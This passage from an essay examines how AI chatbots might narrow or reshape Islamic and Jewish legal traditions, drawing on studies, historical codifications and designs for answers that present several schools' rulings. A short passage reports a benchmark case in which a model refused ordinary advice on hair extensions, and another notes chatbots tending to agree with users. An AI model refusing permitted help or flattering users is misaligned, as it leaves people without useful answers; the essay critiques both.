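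The experiment's design limits what we can learn from it about narrowing. Thompson and colleagues measured which cases judges cited and how the judges described them, but not who won. They published only one version of each article, so the experiment can't show whether a slanted summary would have spread a slanted reading. They also chose cases that judges already cited fairly often, because an effect on rarely cited ones would have been hard to detect. A precedent as marginal as Ahmad ibn Hanbal's second view on the absent funeral prayer would probably not have been in the sample.

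The experiment also doesn't show whether judges cited more cases or only different ones. A judge might have cited the case with an article instead of its twin without one, and that substitution would count twice in the comparison, as a gain for one case and a loss for the other. If judges did cite more cases, Wikipedia may have broadened the range of precedents in use, and a chatbot that made neglected rulings easy to find could do the same.

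Finally, everyone who opened one of these articles saw much the same text. A chatbot's answer depends on the question and the user, so its influence on a community of scholars may be less uniform.

### Indian writers and American suggestions

Unlike the Irish judges, who looked something up, people can be influenced by AI without asking it anything. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, about half of the participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

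The AI's most frequent suggestions included pizza and sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. In a typical task, Indian participants accepted 25 percent of the suggestions and Americans accepted 19 percent. Suggestions supplied about 53 percent of the Indians' final text and 42 percent of the Americans', even though the Indians had to edit them more often. With AI, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans', and some Indians described their own food and festivals as if explaining them to a Western reader. Essays by people from the same country also became more alike.

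This is direct evidence that a model's default can pull people from different cultures toward one style, as Sourati and colleagues fear. But the researchers examined only what people wrote while the suggestions were on screen. An Indian participant who let the model write that her favorite festival was Christmas may still have preferred Diwali. The participants were also crowdworkers paid a fixed $2, so they had a reason to finish quickly, and the suggestions cut the Indians' average time per task by 35 percent. A scholar writing a ruling under his own name has more reason to read a suggestion before accepting it.

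To change what a tradition holds, AI suggestions would have to change the writer's beliefs or reach an audience that trusts the writer. There is some evidence that they can change beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with a model that favored one side of an issue moved people's own views toward that side. Reaching a trusting audience may matter more in religion. If an imam accepts a suggested phrase that leans toward another school because it sounds fine, hundreds of people could hear it on Friday as his teaching, whether or not he would defend it.

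The study also suggests that giving the model context offers some protection. When the researchers tested the model beforehand, it switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. A sermon that opens by naming the Hanafi school and its books would probably get more Hanafi suggestions than one that opens with "Islam teaches".

### AI and the topics scientists study

Research on scientists provides evidence about a whole community of experts over many years. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study accepted by *Nature*, analyzed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods and found 310,957, or 0.75 percent of the total. They used another model to represent each paper as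 a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how wide an area each batch of papers covered.

Batches of papers that used AI typically covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Using AI may therefore have helped scientists' careers while reducing the variety of research in their fields.

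Hao and colleagues compare papers that use AI with papers that don't. They say that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but the comparison doesn't show this, because adding a narrow group of papers to the literature doesn't remove any topics from it. Science as a whole would narrow only if researchers gave up other topics to write these papers. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

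The study's data also mainly covers decades of conventional machine learning, in which scientists use programs to find patterns in measurements, rather than AI that answers questions. The results for language models are preliminary. Pattern-finding programs need a lot of data, and Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI most where data was plentiful. A topic's earlier impact and funding were almost unrelated to how much scientists used AI.

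This resembles the way models handle a school best when there is plenty of text about it, but religious questions arise differently from research questions. A biologist can choose a problem because the data exists, while a widow asks about her husband's funeral because he died, and a chatbot will give her some answer however little has been written on the point. The result applies more naturally to scholars who choose their own topics. A doctoral student who relies on AI to search old legal texts may prefer a school whose books are already digitized, and over time that school could attract a growing share of the research.

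Another of the study's findings may matter more for a tradition that consists of argument. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", because the researchers respond to one popular work but not to each other. Jurists who all consulted the same chatbot could likewise end up issuing rulings without answering one another's objections. The number of readings might not fall, so one would have to check whether the jurists still cite and dispute one another.

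## What print and legal codes did to earlier traditions

ChatGPT is only four years old, so no tradition yet has scholars who grew up with it. People who worry about AI's effect on traditions and people who expect traditions to absorb it therefore both argue from history. Those who worry cite codification, which reduces a disputed body of law or teaching to one authoritative text. Others reply that scholars soon start arguing about the new text. Both sides have good examples, whose details suggest when each is likely to be right.

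### Karo's code and Isserles's glosses

Morsel-Eisenberg (2024), in *On Halakhah, History, Order, and Meaning*, argues that Joseph Karo wrote his code of Jewish law partly to cope with an overload of customs and rulings. Karo, a small child when Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, eventually settled in Safed, in Galilee, where immigrants had formed twelve separate Jewish communities, many with their own customs. Printing also let judges buy rulings from places whose scholars they had never heard of. Moses Isserles, a younger rabbi in Cracow, had the same problem and complained that the work was long, the time was short and he was lazy.

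In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Codification of Law*, the legal scholar Menachem Elon writes that Karo spent 20 years surveying the sources, including the works of 32 leading authorities, and then condensed his conclusions into the Shulchan Aruch, or "prepared table". A press in Venice first printed it in full in 1565. It gives rulings without sources or scholars' names, and is divided into thirty parts so that a reader could finish it every month.

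Karo reached most of these rulings by a kind of vote. If the medieval authorities Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher ben Jehiel had all discussed a point, he followed any two who agreed, unless most other scholars disagreed and custom was also against it. If only two had discussed it and they differed, he consulted five more. He admitted that it would be better to weigh each opinion against the Talmud, but said this would take far too long.

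The vote disadvantaged the Ashkenazim, the Jews of Germany and eastern Europe. Alfasi and Maimonides came from the Jewish world of North Africa and Muslim Spain, and only Asher came from Germany. If the first two agreed on 80 of every 100 disputed points, Asher could affect the result on only 20, although he had a third of the votes.

Some rabbis objected to codes in general. Judah Loew of Prague preferred a judge who reasoned from the Talmud, even if he sometimes made mistakes, to one who followed a single book "in a blind manner". His brother Hayyim ben Bezalel thought it natural for scholars to disagree, since people's minds differ as their faces do. Reiner's *The Ashkenazi Élite at the Beginning of the Modern Era* quotes a passage in which Hayyim compares relying on another author's rulings to eating at someone else's table, although people prefer food cooked to their own taste. Solomon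 Luria called Karo's method "compromise" and wrote a rival work that went back to the Talmud for its rulings.

Isserles also thought Karo had neglected Ashkenazic scholars, but he chose to add to the code. His glosses, which he called a tablecloth for Karo's table, record Ashkenazic customs and the views of later authorities. Printers set them into Karo's text, so readers saw both traditions on one page. Other scholars then added commentaries. One commentator, Joshua Falk, wanted to forbid judges to rule from the code without consulting his commentary.

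Fram points out in *The Codification of Jewish Law on the Cusp of Modernity* that no government or communal body imposed the Shulchan Aruch. It succeeded partly because its short rulings suited rabbis who needed quick answers. Davis (2002) finds in *The Reception of the "Shulḥan 'Arukh"* that people used it widely almost at once but took much longer to accept it as an authority. Rival codes began to go out of print around 1600 and had largely disappeared by the 1640s. In Germany, the success of Isserles's version was not certain until after 1650, about 85 years after the Venice edition. Elon thinks the massacres of 1648, which destroyed many centers of Jewish learning, made scholars more willing to accept an existing code.

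Davis notes that a code can erase local differences or preserve them by writing them down. This one did both, keeping Ashkenazic law distinct from that of the Sephardim, the Jews of Spanish descent, but making customs within the Ashkenazic world more alike. In the fifteenth century, German Jews still thought of custom mainly as belonging to a town or region. One famous rabbi believed his daughter's death was punishment for leading prayers in Regensburg without following all its customs. Isserles probably meant to record only the customs of Poland, but the title page of the Cracow edition listed Germany too. Hayyim accused the printer of making a similar addition to another of Isserles's books to sell more copies. German towns kept some customs of their own, but over the next century German Jews came to accept a Polish rabbi's glosses as their law.

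Scholars kept arguing about the law. In the nineteenth century Solomon Ganzfried wrote a popular short code, and later authorities reissued it, replacing some of his rulings with their own. Mosaic's *The Art of Halakhah* (2013) describes a code used this way as "a form, not an essence". But no new code has replaced Karo's in more than four centuries, whereas earlier ones had appeared every century or two. Elon attributes what could look like freezing mainly to Jewish emancipation, after which Jewish courts lost much of their authority and there was less demand for a complete code.

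### One recitation of the Qur'an

Muslims accept several ways of reciting the Qur'an, which scholars trace back through named reciters. In the opening chapter, God is the "master" of the Day of Judgment in the Hafs recitation and its "king" in the Warsh recitation, a difference of one long vowel. Most Muslims today hear only the Hafs recitation.

A common explanation for the spread of the Hafs recitation of the Quran is that Egypt printed it. In 1924 a government committee produced an edition in that recitation. Jibril says the edition was meant to give Egyptian religious education a unified text, and that other countries then adopted it almost universally. PLURIEL, a network of researchers on Islam, also says the edition gradually became the most popular reference in the Islamic world.

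The dates don't fit this explanation well. Hafs was already dominant in some regions long before 1924. Muhammad Sunni quotes the scholar al-Mar'ashi, who died around 1737, as saying that Hafs was the recitation adopted in his lands. The Cairo edition also seems to have spread slowly. IDEO's conference report *The Cairo Edition of the Qurʾān 1924* (2021) summarizes research by Philipp Bruckmayr, who found that the edition had little influence in the Arab world until Saudi Arabia copied it, with only two letters changed, for the Medina Qur'an. King Fahd began that project in 1985, six decades after the Cairo edition. The blog post *Giza1924, KFE* (2024) denies that the 1924 edition contributed much to the spread of Hafs.

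Print therefore probably strengthened the Hafs recitation, which was already displacing others, and it did so most effectively once a wealthy state was producing the copies. It is hard to say how much difference print made without knowing how fast Hafs was spreading before. Anyone who blames AI for the decline of a minority reading will face the same problem, because the reading may have been declining anyway.

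The other recitations survive. Grodzki notes in *Between the Lines of the Ḥafṣ and Warš Readings of the Qur’an* that the recitation of Nafi, to which Warsh belongs, is still printed in North-West and West Africa. Elsewhere, specialists still learn the other recitations from teachers and receive licenses to pass them on. Experts may know as many recitations as they did in 1900, but an ordinary worshipper in Cairo or Jakarta seldom hears more than one.

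### Translated law in British India

In 1772 Warren Hastings, the British governor of Bengal, decided that the courts should apply Muslim law to Muslims and Hindu law to Hindus in matters such as marriage and inheritance. He believed that the Hindus' laws were in ancient Sanskrit texts, which no European in Calcutta could read. *Anglo-Hindu law* reports that the British hired pandits (Hindu scholars) and that translators turned the Sanskrit into a local language and then into English. The *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century manual of Hanafi law, appeared in English in 1791, translated from a Persian version.

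British officials in India tended to treat Islamic legal works such as the *Hidaya* as complete codes. *The Birth of Anglo-Muhammadan Law in India* (Islamic Law Blog, 2020) explains that this obscured how differently English and Islamic law worked. The *Hidaya* reports disagreements between Abu Hanifa and his own students, and a Hanafi jurist would have studied it with a teacher and alongside other books. A judge who wanted a single rule could ignore the disagreements and use the book without a teacher or the other texts.

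At first, the courts employed Muslim and Hindu scholars to advise on the law. A regulation of 1832 allowed criminal courts to do without the Muslim law officer's fatwa, according to a glossary entry on Bibliomania, and the post ended in 1864. The Hindu scholars, known as pandits, lost their court posts at the same time. The Government of India later defended the change by saying that judges now had good English textbooks and plenty of earlier decisions to consult.

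Local custom was one of the main things the translated texts displaced. In a dispute over who could appoint a town's *qazi*, or Muslim judge, the Madras High Court disregarded the local Muslims' practice and relied on the *Hidaya* to rule that only the government could. Courts also used the translated texts where no statute expressly required it. Islamic Law Blog's *Anglo-Muhammadan Law and "Justice, Equity and Good Conscience"* (2020) gives the example of pre-emption, a right to buy certain property ahead of other buyers. Judges generally applied Muslim law to pre-emption disputes between Muslims because they thought that was fair.

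Hindu custom regained some legal force in 1868, when the Privy Council in London held that clear proof of a custom outweighs the written text. But families now had to prove in court customs that had once been common knowledge among their neighbors.

Muslim scholars continued to work outside the courts. In 1866, two years after the law officers' posts ended, a group of them founded a seminary at Deoband, which taught Hanafi law and later issued fatwas by post. Many deserted wives were trapped in their marriages because Hanafi law, as the courts applied it, hardly ever allowed them a divorce. Ashraf Ali Thanawi, a Deoband graduate, consulted Maliki scholars and argued in the 1930s that Hanafis could follow the more generous Maliki rule in such cases. A 1939 law gave Muslim wives several grounds for divorce and relied partly on this reasoning.

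A reading from a school with few followers in India therefore entered Indian law 75 years after the courts had dismissed their muftis. This happened because people still trained as muftis and a legislature was willing to listen. Much of the rest of the colonial system lasted, and WLUML's *Islamic Law and the Colonial Encounter in British India* says it supported the legal systems of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh after independence.

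### The size of an olive

Books can also change a tradition without a new code or a government order. In *Rupture and Reconstruction* (1994), the historian Haym Soloveitchik argues that Orthodox Jews used to learn much of their religion by imitation, from parents, neighbors and the synagogue, and now learn it mainly from texts.

One of his examples is the Passover meal, at which Jews must eat a piece of matzah at least the size of an olive. For centuries people knew the amount from watching their parents. In the eighteenth century, two of the most respected rabbis in Europe concluded from the texts that the correct amount was about double. Almost nobody, even among scholars, changed how much they ate. Around 1940 the Hazon Ish, the rabbi who distrusted manuscripts that no line of teachers had handed down, published a similar argument. Within a decade people had begun to eat more matzah, and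 by the 1990s the larger amount was close to standard among younger Orthodox Jews.

Soloveitchik thinks the difference was that imitation had lost its authority. Migration, secular movements and the Holocaust had broken up the communities in which habit was a reliable guide. Earlier rabbis had often assumed that a common practice must be right and looked for a way to justify it. For instance, picking bones out of fish resembles the sorting that Jewish law forbids on the Sabbath. But Jews had always eaten fish on the Sabbath, so scholars assumed there was some justification. By the early twentieth century, an influential commentary on the Shulchan Aruch judged practices by the written sources alone.

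Over about a generation, an opinion that had been on record for two centuries with almost no followers replaced what nearly everyone did at home. This is closer to reshaping than to narrowing. Soloveitchik regards the change as lasting, and writes that the Orthodoxy he grew up in scarcely exists any more.

His essay is an interpretation. He says that he discovered no new facts and that its value depends on whether readers recognize their own experience in it. Many readers did, and Eleff, in *On the Reception of “Rupture and Reconstruction”*, credits him with introducing the word "mimetic" to Orthodox Jews. But Hillel Goldberg, in *Responding to “Rupture and Reconstruction”*, questions his evidence and methods, and Woolf, in *The Canopy’s Dissolution*, notes that he leaves out the Jews of the Middle East and North Africa, who had also learned by imitation.

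Some teachers kept or gained authority as book learning grew. The Jewish Press (2022) reports that readers took Soloveitchik's essay to explain several changes, including the rising authority of yeshiva heads, but that he considered parts of the essay's reception a serious misunderstanding. If the readers were right about yeshiva heads, authority moved from parents to the experts who could interpret the books.

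### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Could scholars write on the text? | Did a state impose it? | Which teachers remained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulchan Aruch | Yes, on the same page | No | Rabbis trained in the Talmud |
| Cairo and Medina Qur'ans | No, but other editions stayed in use | States produced them, and Egypt meant its edition for religious education | Licensed reciters |
| British India | Judges could, through their decisions; muftis and pandits only outside the courts | Yes | None as court advisers after 1864, but many in seminaries |
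| Orthodox practice | Yes, and new books multiplied | No | Yeshiva heads, but parents counted for less |

A rival reading was more likely to survive if a capable defender could write it into a commentary on the new text. Isserles did this for Ashkenazic law, but a small German town might have nobody who could defend its customs in a commentary that printers would want to sell. Maimonides' earlier code shows what could happen to a code without friendly glosses. He had left out his sources and took no account of the French and German rabbis, whose work he didn't know. His code had only a limited role among Ashkenazim, and hostile criticism helped to keep it from becoming the standard.

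State power mattered most in India, where litigants couldn't choose to ignore the *Hidaya*. But traditions could also change greatly without compulsion, as when Orthodox families began eating more matzah.

Teachers seem to have mattered most. Minority readings survived or came back where people still trained in them, as with the Deoband scholars and the reciters. The authority of home practice did not recover, probably because whole neighborhoods had taught it and no school could replace them.

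Four cases are too few to separate these causes, and they are not a random sample, because historians write more about codes that succeeded. But they count against the idea that traditions always recover. Even where variety returned, it took decades and often differed from what people had lost.

### How a model differs from a code

Readers can't ask a printed code how it applies to their case. The drafters of the Prussian and Napoleonic codes hoped that every citizen would be able to understand the law, but as Elon notes, people soon found that they still needed lawyers. Karo likewise hoped that students would read his code, and it could replace much of a rabbi's library, but someone with an unusual problem still needed a rabbi to work out which paragraph applied. A model can also work this out, or at least appear to, so people can consult it instead of visiting a rabbi.

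This difference supports those who worry about AI, because teachers kept minority readings alive. Print somewhat reduced the need for teachers. The Forward, discussing the historian David Ruderman's work, says that the spread of books helped make Jews less dependent on rabbis. Jewish Action (2019) extended Soloveitchik's argument to the internet, which it described as replacing parents, teachers and communal norms as a source of knowledge. But readers of most books and websites still have to apply the contents themselves.

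A model can also adapt to the person asking, which partly answers Hayyim's complaint about eating at another man's table. As a young rabbi, Karo told the Jews of Pleven, in today's Bulgaria, that Ashkenazic immigrants could give up their stricter rules of slaughter and follow local practice. A model could instead help each family keep its own rules, if the family mentioned them and the model knew them.

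The disadvantage is that a model's users no longer share a text. Isserles, Luria and Hayyim could all object to Karo's code because they had read the same book. If a model gives a thousand people slightly different answers about kosher slaughter, nobody can write a gloss that reaches them all. There might be more variety than under a code but less argument about it, and on MacIntyre's account, argument is what makes a tradition living.

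A model's owner can change it overnight, which is arguably an advantage. If a chatbot misstates the Maliki view of the absent funeral prayer, its developer can correct the answer for everyone within days, whereas Karo could not recall a faulty edition from Salonika. But the slow acceptance of the Shulchan Aruch gave critics most of a century to respond. A developer trying to make a model more concise could accidentally alter thousands of answers about religious law, and rabbis and muftis might not notice for months.

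When rival codes went out of print in the seventeenth century, scholars could also still consult the copies they had. But once a company withdraws a model, outsiders usually can't check what it used to answer. If anyone can download the model's weights, a seminary could keep an old version and compare it with the new one. The Cairo edition also named its editors and gave its sources, according to *Giza1924, KFE*, so a scholar who disagreed knew whom and what to criticize.

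Finally, a model's answers can include dissenting opinions, which is an advantage over Karo's text alone but a smaller one over the books people actually used. Anyone who opened the Shulchan Aruch with Isserles's glosses saw the disagreement without asking. A model can cover far more opinions than fit on a page, but it may leave them out unless the user asks. The *Hidaya* also included dissenting opinions, but British judges still used it to find a single rule.

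Private use of chatbots is voluntary, so it resembles the change among Orthodox Jews more than the one in British India. This would no longer hold if a court or religious ministry adopted a model's answers and dismissed its muftis, as the colonial courts did once they had English textbooks. The Orthodox case is also an imperfect guide, because the new books pushed people toward stricter practice. An author who fears permitting a sin has good reason to recommend the larger piece of matzah, but a family using a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might get the answer that the piece they already eat is big enough.

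## Presenting several schools' readings as a remedy

Some writers on AI want chatbots to show disagreement as plainly as Isserles's glosses do in the Shulchan Aruch. Ahmad recommends that Islamic chatbots show several authoritative opinions where they exist and label each with its school.

Models don't always present several schools' readings. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of open Arabic models, includes a sample answer on when a traveler may shorten the daily prayers. The answer gives a distance of about 83 kilometers and the rule that someone who intends to stay more than four days must pray in full, without naming a school. Hanafis set the limit at fifteen days, so a Hanafi on a ten-day business trip would get another school's ruling and couldn't tell this from the answer. Another sample answer mentions that some scholars regard deliberate neglect of prayer as disbelief, but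 doesn't identify them.

A multi-school answer reports several schools' readings and attributes each to its school. There are several ways to write one, and they protect different things.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a man's grandmother has died abroad, and he asks a chatbot whether he can pray the funeral prayer for her at home. The developer could have the model list every school's reading:

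> Hanafis and Malikis say no, because they regard the Prophet's prayer for the Negus as a privilege unique to the Prophet. Shafi'is and Hanbalis say yes, because the report is authentic and nobody has shown that the prayer was such a privilege. Some scholars, following a second view held by Ahmad ibn Hanbal, allow the prayer only if nobody prayed over her where she died. In any case, you can ask God to forgive her.

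*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls this Overton pluralism, which means that an answer covers all the reasonable positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a public finds acceptable.

Alternatively, the model could ask which school the man follows and answer within it. If he is a Hanafi, he would read:

> The Hanafi school requires the body to be present, so you can't offer the funeral prayer for her from here. You can supplicate for her at any time. Shafi'is and Hanbalis rule differently.

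SeekersGuidance does much the same in its own article. It explains the Hanafi ruling at length, then reports the Hanbali and Shafi'i positions and asks readers to treat such differences as a mercy. Sorensen and colleagues use the term "steerable pluralism" for a model's ability to reliably take a requested perspective. They also describe distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match the proportions of views in a population. That would suit a simulated opinion poll but not a legal question, since some mourners would be told yes and others no, and neither group would know about the other answer.

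Tests of models on Islamic law have covered steerability better than Overton pluralism. Atif and colleagues (2025) and *IslamicMMLU* (2026) both name a school and check whether the model gives that school's ruling. The closest thing to an Overton test is a group of questions in *IslamicMMLU* about where the schools agree and differ. The best models got 82.9 percent of these right according to the paper's detailed results, but 76.7 percent according to its text. The questions ask a model to pick one of four options, so they don't show whether it would mention other schools to someone who hadn't asked.

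A third design shows two readings side by side with the reasons for each:

> All four schools accept that the Prophet held a funeral prayer for the Negus, who had died in Ethiopia. Shafi'is and Hanbalis take this as an example for all Muslims, unless someone can show that it was meant for the Prophet alone. Hanafis and Malikis take it as an exception, because many of his companions later died far away and he held no such prayer for them. The schools disagree about how much that omission proves.

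In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) recommends labeled, contrasting readings of this kind for law, scripture and literature. He is a computer scientist who draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. He proposes designs in the paper but does not test them. One of his examples is a program that interprets a Shakespeare sonnet as a love poem, as a poem about power and as a text with no stable meaning.

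Razeghi also counts two alternatives as distinct only if they differ in their conclusion, the evidence they cite or the conditions they assume, such as the tradition they follow. In Atif and colleagues' test set, the Hanafi and Maliki entries on the absent prayer give the same ruling and the same reason, so they differ only in the name of the school. A list organized by school can therefore have four entries but only two rulings, and still leave out Ahmad's second view. Mathabah's *Funeral Prayer in Absentia* instead groups jurists by ruling, into those who permit the prayer without conditions, those who permit it under certain conditions, and those who think it best not to offer it.

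Razeghi suggests measuring plurality by the share of acceptable answers that a response includes. On that measure, the bare four-school list would score two out of three here. The answer written for a Hanafi would score one out of three without its last sentence, although it might be exactly what he needed.

The fourth design leaves the answer to a system that people within the tradition run. What it says then depends on who they are. A chatbot that followed the published view of the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia would answer:

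> Yes, you may pray for her. This is the view of al-Shafi'i, of Ahmad ibn Hanbal and of most of the early Muslims.

Magisterium AI, Fanar and Ansari are often cited as systems of this kind, though "run by the tradition" describes them loosely. A startup built Magisterium AI, the state of Qatar backs Fanar, and Ansari is an open-source project. Ahmad's survey lists presenting multiple scholarly views as one of Ansari's features, so Ansari may already combine the fourth design with the first.

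Official bodies have built simpler tools. According to Ahmad, Dubai's "Virtual Ifta" answers a fixed set of common questions, and robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca can connect pilgrims to a human scholar by video.

A specialized system isn't necessarily more accurate. On the legal questions in *IslamicMMLU*, a version of Fanar with its own Islamic retrieval system scored 77 percent, and 11 general models scored higher. But a specialized system may be firmer under pressure from Muslim users, which *JaleesBench* (2026) tests. In one example, a woman whose mother has just died flatters the chatbot and asks it to help organize a large mourning gathering. The specialized system Ansari comforted her but declined to help with ritual wailing, which Islamic law forbids, while the general model Gemma-4-31B helped her plan it.

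In another example, a user who had said she was a practising Muslim asked for advice on hair extensions and told the model to leave religion out of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a general model, declined, and *JaleesBench* gave the refusal full marks. But many Hanafi jurists allow extensions that aren't made of human hair, so asking about the material and her school might have helped her more than refusing. A test that rewards firmness can work against showing people the range of readings in their tradition.

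### Ibn Rushd and the Talmud page

Scholars were comparing schools long before AI. Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century judge from Córdoba known in Europe as Averroes, wrote a survey of legal disagreements called *Bidayat al-mujtahid*, or "The Distinguished Jurist's Primer". According to Islam.wiki, he sets out the positions on each question and then traces the disagreement to its cause, which may be a disputed report, an ambiguous verse, a different use of analogy or a conflict between two principles. A student who learns this way knows what it would take to choose between the positions.

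This is close to the third design, but Ibn Rushd did not pretend to be neutral. He gives the reports on both sides of whether a funeral prayer may take place inside a mosque, then says that the one Hanafis rely on is "not established" (Virtual Mosque, *Ibn Rushd, Abu Hurairah and The Funeral Prayer?*). He also belonged to a school. Diwan Press' *Ibn Rushd* (2024) presents him as a great Maliki jurist who wanted to revitalize Islam. Berriah (2026) objects to modern readings that separate the commentator on Aristotle from the jurist who wrote the *Bidayat*. Readers of the survey could find out who wrote it and allow for his views.

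The printed Talmud lets students read an explanation and an objection to it on the same page. The Talmud's text runs down the middle, with the commentary of Rashi, an eleventh-century French scholar, on one side and the Tosafot on the other. The Tosafot are notes by later scholars, several of them Rashi's descendants, who often dispute his explanations. Daniel Bomberg, a Christian printer in Venice, published the first complete printed edition around 1520, and most later editions have kept his arrangement.

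The layout also gave more prominence to some commentators than others. Rashi and most of the Tosafists worked in France and Germany, while Spanish commentators such as Nahmanides usually appeared in separate books, which a student had to know about to look up.

Both works were for students, who had teachers and years to study. The man whose grandmother died has to decide what to do this week. He may find a page of unresolved argument less useful than a student would, and he probably has nobody to argue it through with.

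### How often the schools disagree

A chatbot that listed four readings for every question would be tedious if the schools usually agreed. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures for finance. Its test of Arabic financial knowledge includes 2,000 questions from fatwas on 13 websites. It counts a dispute as significant when recognized schools reach materially different rulings, such as when one permits what another forbids.

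| Topic | Questions | Significant disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic bonds (*sukuk*) | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Islamic insurance (*takaful*) | 38 | 10 (26%) |
| Obligatory alms (*zakat*) | 792 | 173 (22%) |
| Excessive uncertainty in contracts (*gharar*) | 149 | 20 (13%) |
| Leasing (*ijara*) | 102 | 12 (12%) |
| Gambling (*maysir*) | 64 | 6 (9%) |
| Cost-plus sales (*murabaha*) | 234 | 20 (9%) |
| Interest (*riba*) | 407 | 32 (8%) |

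The rows add up to 275 disputes in 1,792 questions, or 15.3 percent, but the paper gives a total of 289, or 14.4 percent, which fits the full set of 2,000 questions. The totals probably differ because the table leaves out endowments and two kinds of partnership. These three topics make up about 10 percent of the researchers' collection, so they should account for roughly 200 test questions, close to the 208 that are missing.

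The figure for Islamic bonds is based on only six questions, so little can be concluded from it. Questions about alms account for 60 percent of the disputes, and without them the rate of dispute falls to about one in ten. Elbadry and colleagues also report that 26 percent of the questions involve some disagreement, so in nearly half of those cases the schools' rulings do not materially differ.

The real rate of dispute could well be higher. The researchers counted only disputes that the reference answer mentions, and a mufti answering within his own school need not mention the others. Eight of the 13 websites are Saudi. On the other hand, people may be more likely to write to a mufti when a case is unclear, which would make disputes more common in fatwas than in daily life. The figures also cover only finance, not worship or marriage.

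Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a chatbot could usually say the schools agree, without listing each one's reading. Listing four schools every time would make settled points look disputed. But disputes are common enough to matter. If 14.4 percent of questions are disputed and the questions are independent, someone who asks ten has about a four in five chance of meeting at least one dispute.

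Length is not much of an obstacle either. In the same study, human fatwas were typically about 50 words long and models' answers about 300. The list of readings on the absent prayer takes about 70 words.

However, the scoring gives developers little reason to add such a list. Elbadry and colleagues accept any legitimate ruling on disputed questions. This is fair to models from different backgrounds, but a model can earn full marks by giving one school's ruling without mentioning the others.

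### Choosing the schools

Someone has to decide which schools to include, as al-Tabari did when he left out Ahmad ibn Hanbal. *IslamicMMLU* covers only the four Sunni schools. The researchers say that excluding Shia law limits the benchmark's relevance for about 15 percent of Muslims.

Some Sunnis don't fit the list either. The Ahl al-Hadith, a movement that began in nineteenth-century India, follow reports about the Prophet directly rather than through a school. A page on the website Tohed gives their view that the absent prayer is permissible. It rejects the Hanafi suggestion that the Negus's body was brought before the Prophet in some special way, saying there is no evidence for it. A four-school list would include the Ahl al-Hadith's ruling but leave out the group and how they reached it.

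On modern questions, sorting readings by school may be the wrong way to present the disagreement. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) sets out three positions on whether a patient is dead when the brain has irreversibly stopped working but the heart still beats. Some jurists say yes, and others say that death comes only when the heart stops for good. Still others decline to rule, because the Qur'an teaches humility about what humans can know of the soul. These positions aren't the rulings of the four schools, whose founders lived a thousand years before ventilators. A chatbot that collected only rulings would also miss the third position, since it isn't one.

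Razeghi replies that every system makes such a selection and should do so openly. He proposes that each system have an "artificial horizon", a written statement of its sources, limits and values. Users should be able to read this statement, object to it and switch to another tradition's, and the operator should log every change. A scriptural assistant would begin by naming its tradition and the commentaries it uses.

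This would help users judge a chatbot's selection, as Ibn Rushd's readers could judge his, but it doesn't settle who should make the selection. Razeghi wants authorities within each community to be responsible for the options presented, but the Ahl al-Hadith and the Hanafis would appoint different authorities, and Sunni law has no body that could choose between them.

### Equal space for unequal readings

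A list that includes the right schools can still suggest that their readings have equal standing if it gives each school one line. An opinion that a school itself considers weak would look as respectable as its main ruling.

A developer can deal with much of this by stating each reading's standing, as al-Nawawi did with the opinions on praying at a grave.

But a reading's standing can be disputed. The four schools split evenly on the absent prayer, yet Tohed claims that most scholars accept it, and the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office claims that most early Muslims did. Counting living believers would probably give the opposite result, since the Hanafi school, the largest, rejects the prayer, and so does the Maliki school. A chatbot that calls one reading the majority view should say whether it is counting schools, scholars or believers. Otherwise the label could mislead people more than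 giving the readings equal space would.

### Picking the easiest ruling

Jurists have long warned against going from school to school in search of the easiest answer. An answer that lists several schools' rulings makes this effortless. A person who always picks the most lenient ruling is bound only by the prohibitions that all the schools share.

The harm this could do depends on how often the schools disagree. In the SAHM figures, only 8 percent of the questions about interest involve a significant dispute, so a borrower who shops among the schools will seldom find a way around the ban. Shopping would loosen the rules on alms more, because the schools disagree about those more often.

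It isn't always clear which ruling is the easy one. A busy man might prefer the Hanafi ruling against the absentee funeral prayer because he then has nothing to do, while a grieving man might prefer the Shafi'i ruling that allows it. Jurists sometimes adopt a more generous ruling from another school, as Ashraf Ali Thanawi did for deserted wives in India. But Thanawi gave a reason for his choice, and a user scrolling through a list doesn't have to give one.

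If a list of readings doesn't include each school's reasons, people have little basis for choosing among them except convenience. Asking users first which school they follow works even better than including the reasons, but only if they follow one and answer honestly.

### A view from outside

When a chatbot presents a Hanafi jurist's ruling as one of four options, he might not accept that description of his school, even if the wording is accurate. As Asad would expect, such a survey has its own standpoint, because it treats the reader as someone who has yet to choose.

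Ibn Rushd's survey shows that comparison can also be a practice within a tradition, but he wrote it for people who were learning to judge. A shopkeeper who is given a list of readings and has to weigh reports about the Negus himself takes on a role that Sunni jurists have generally kept for scholars.

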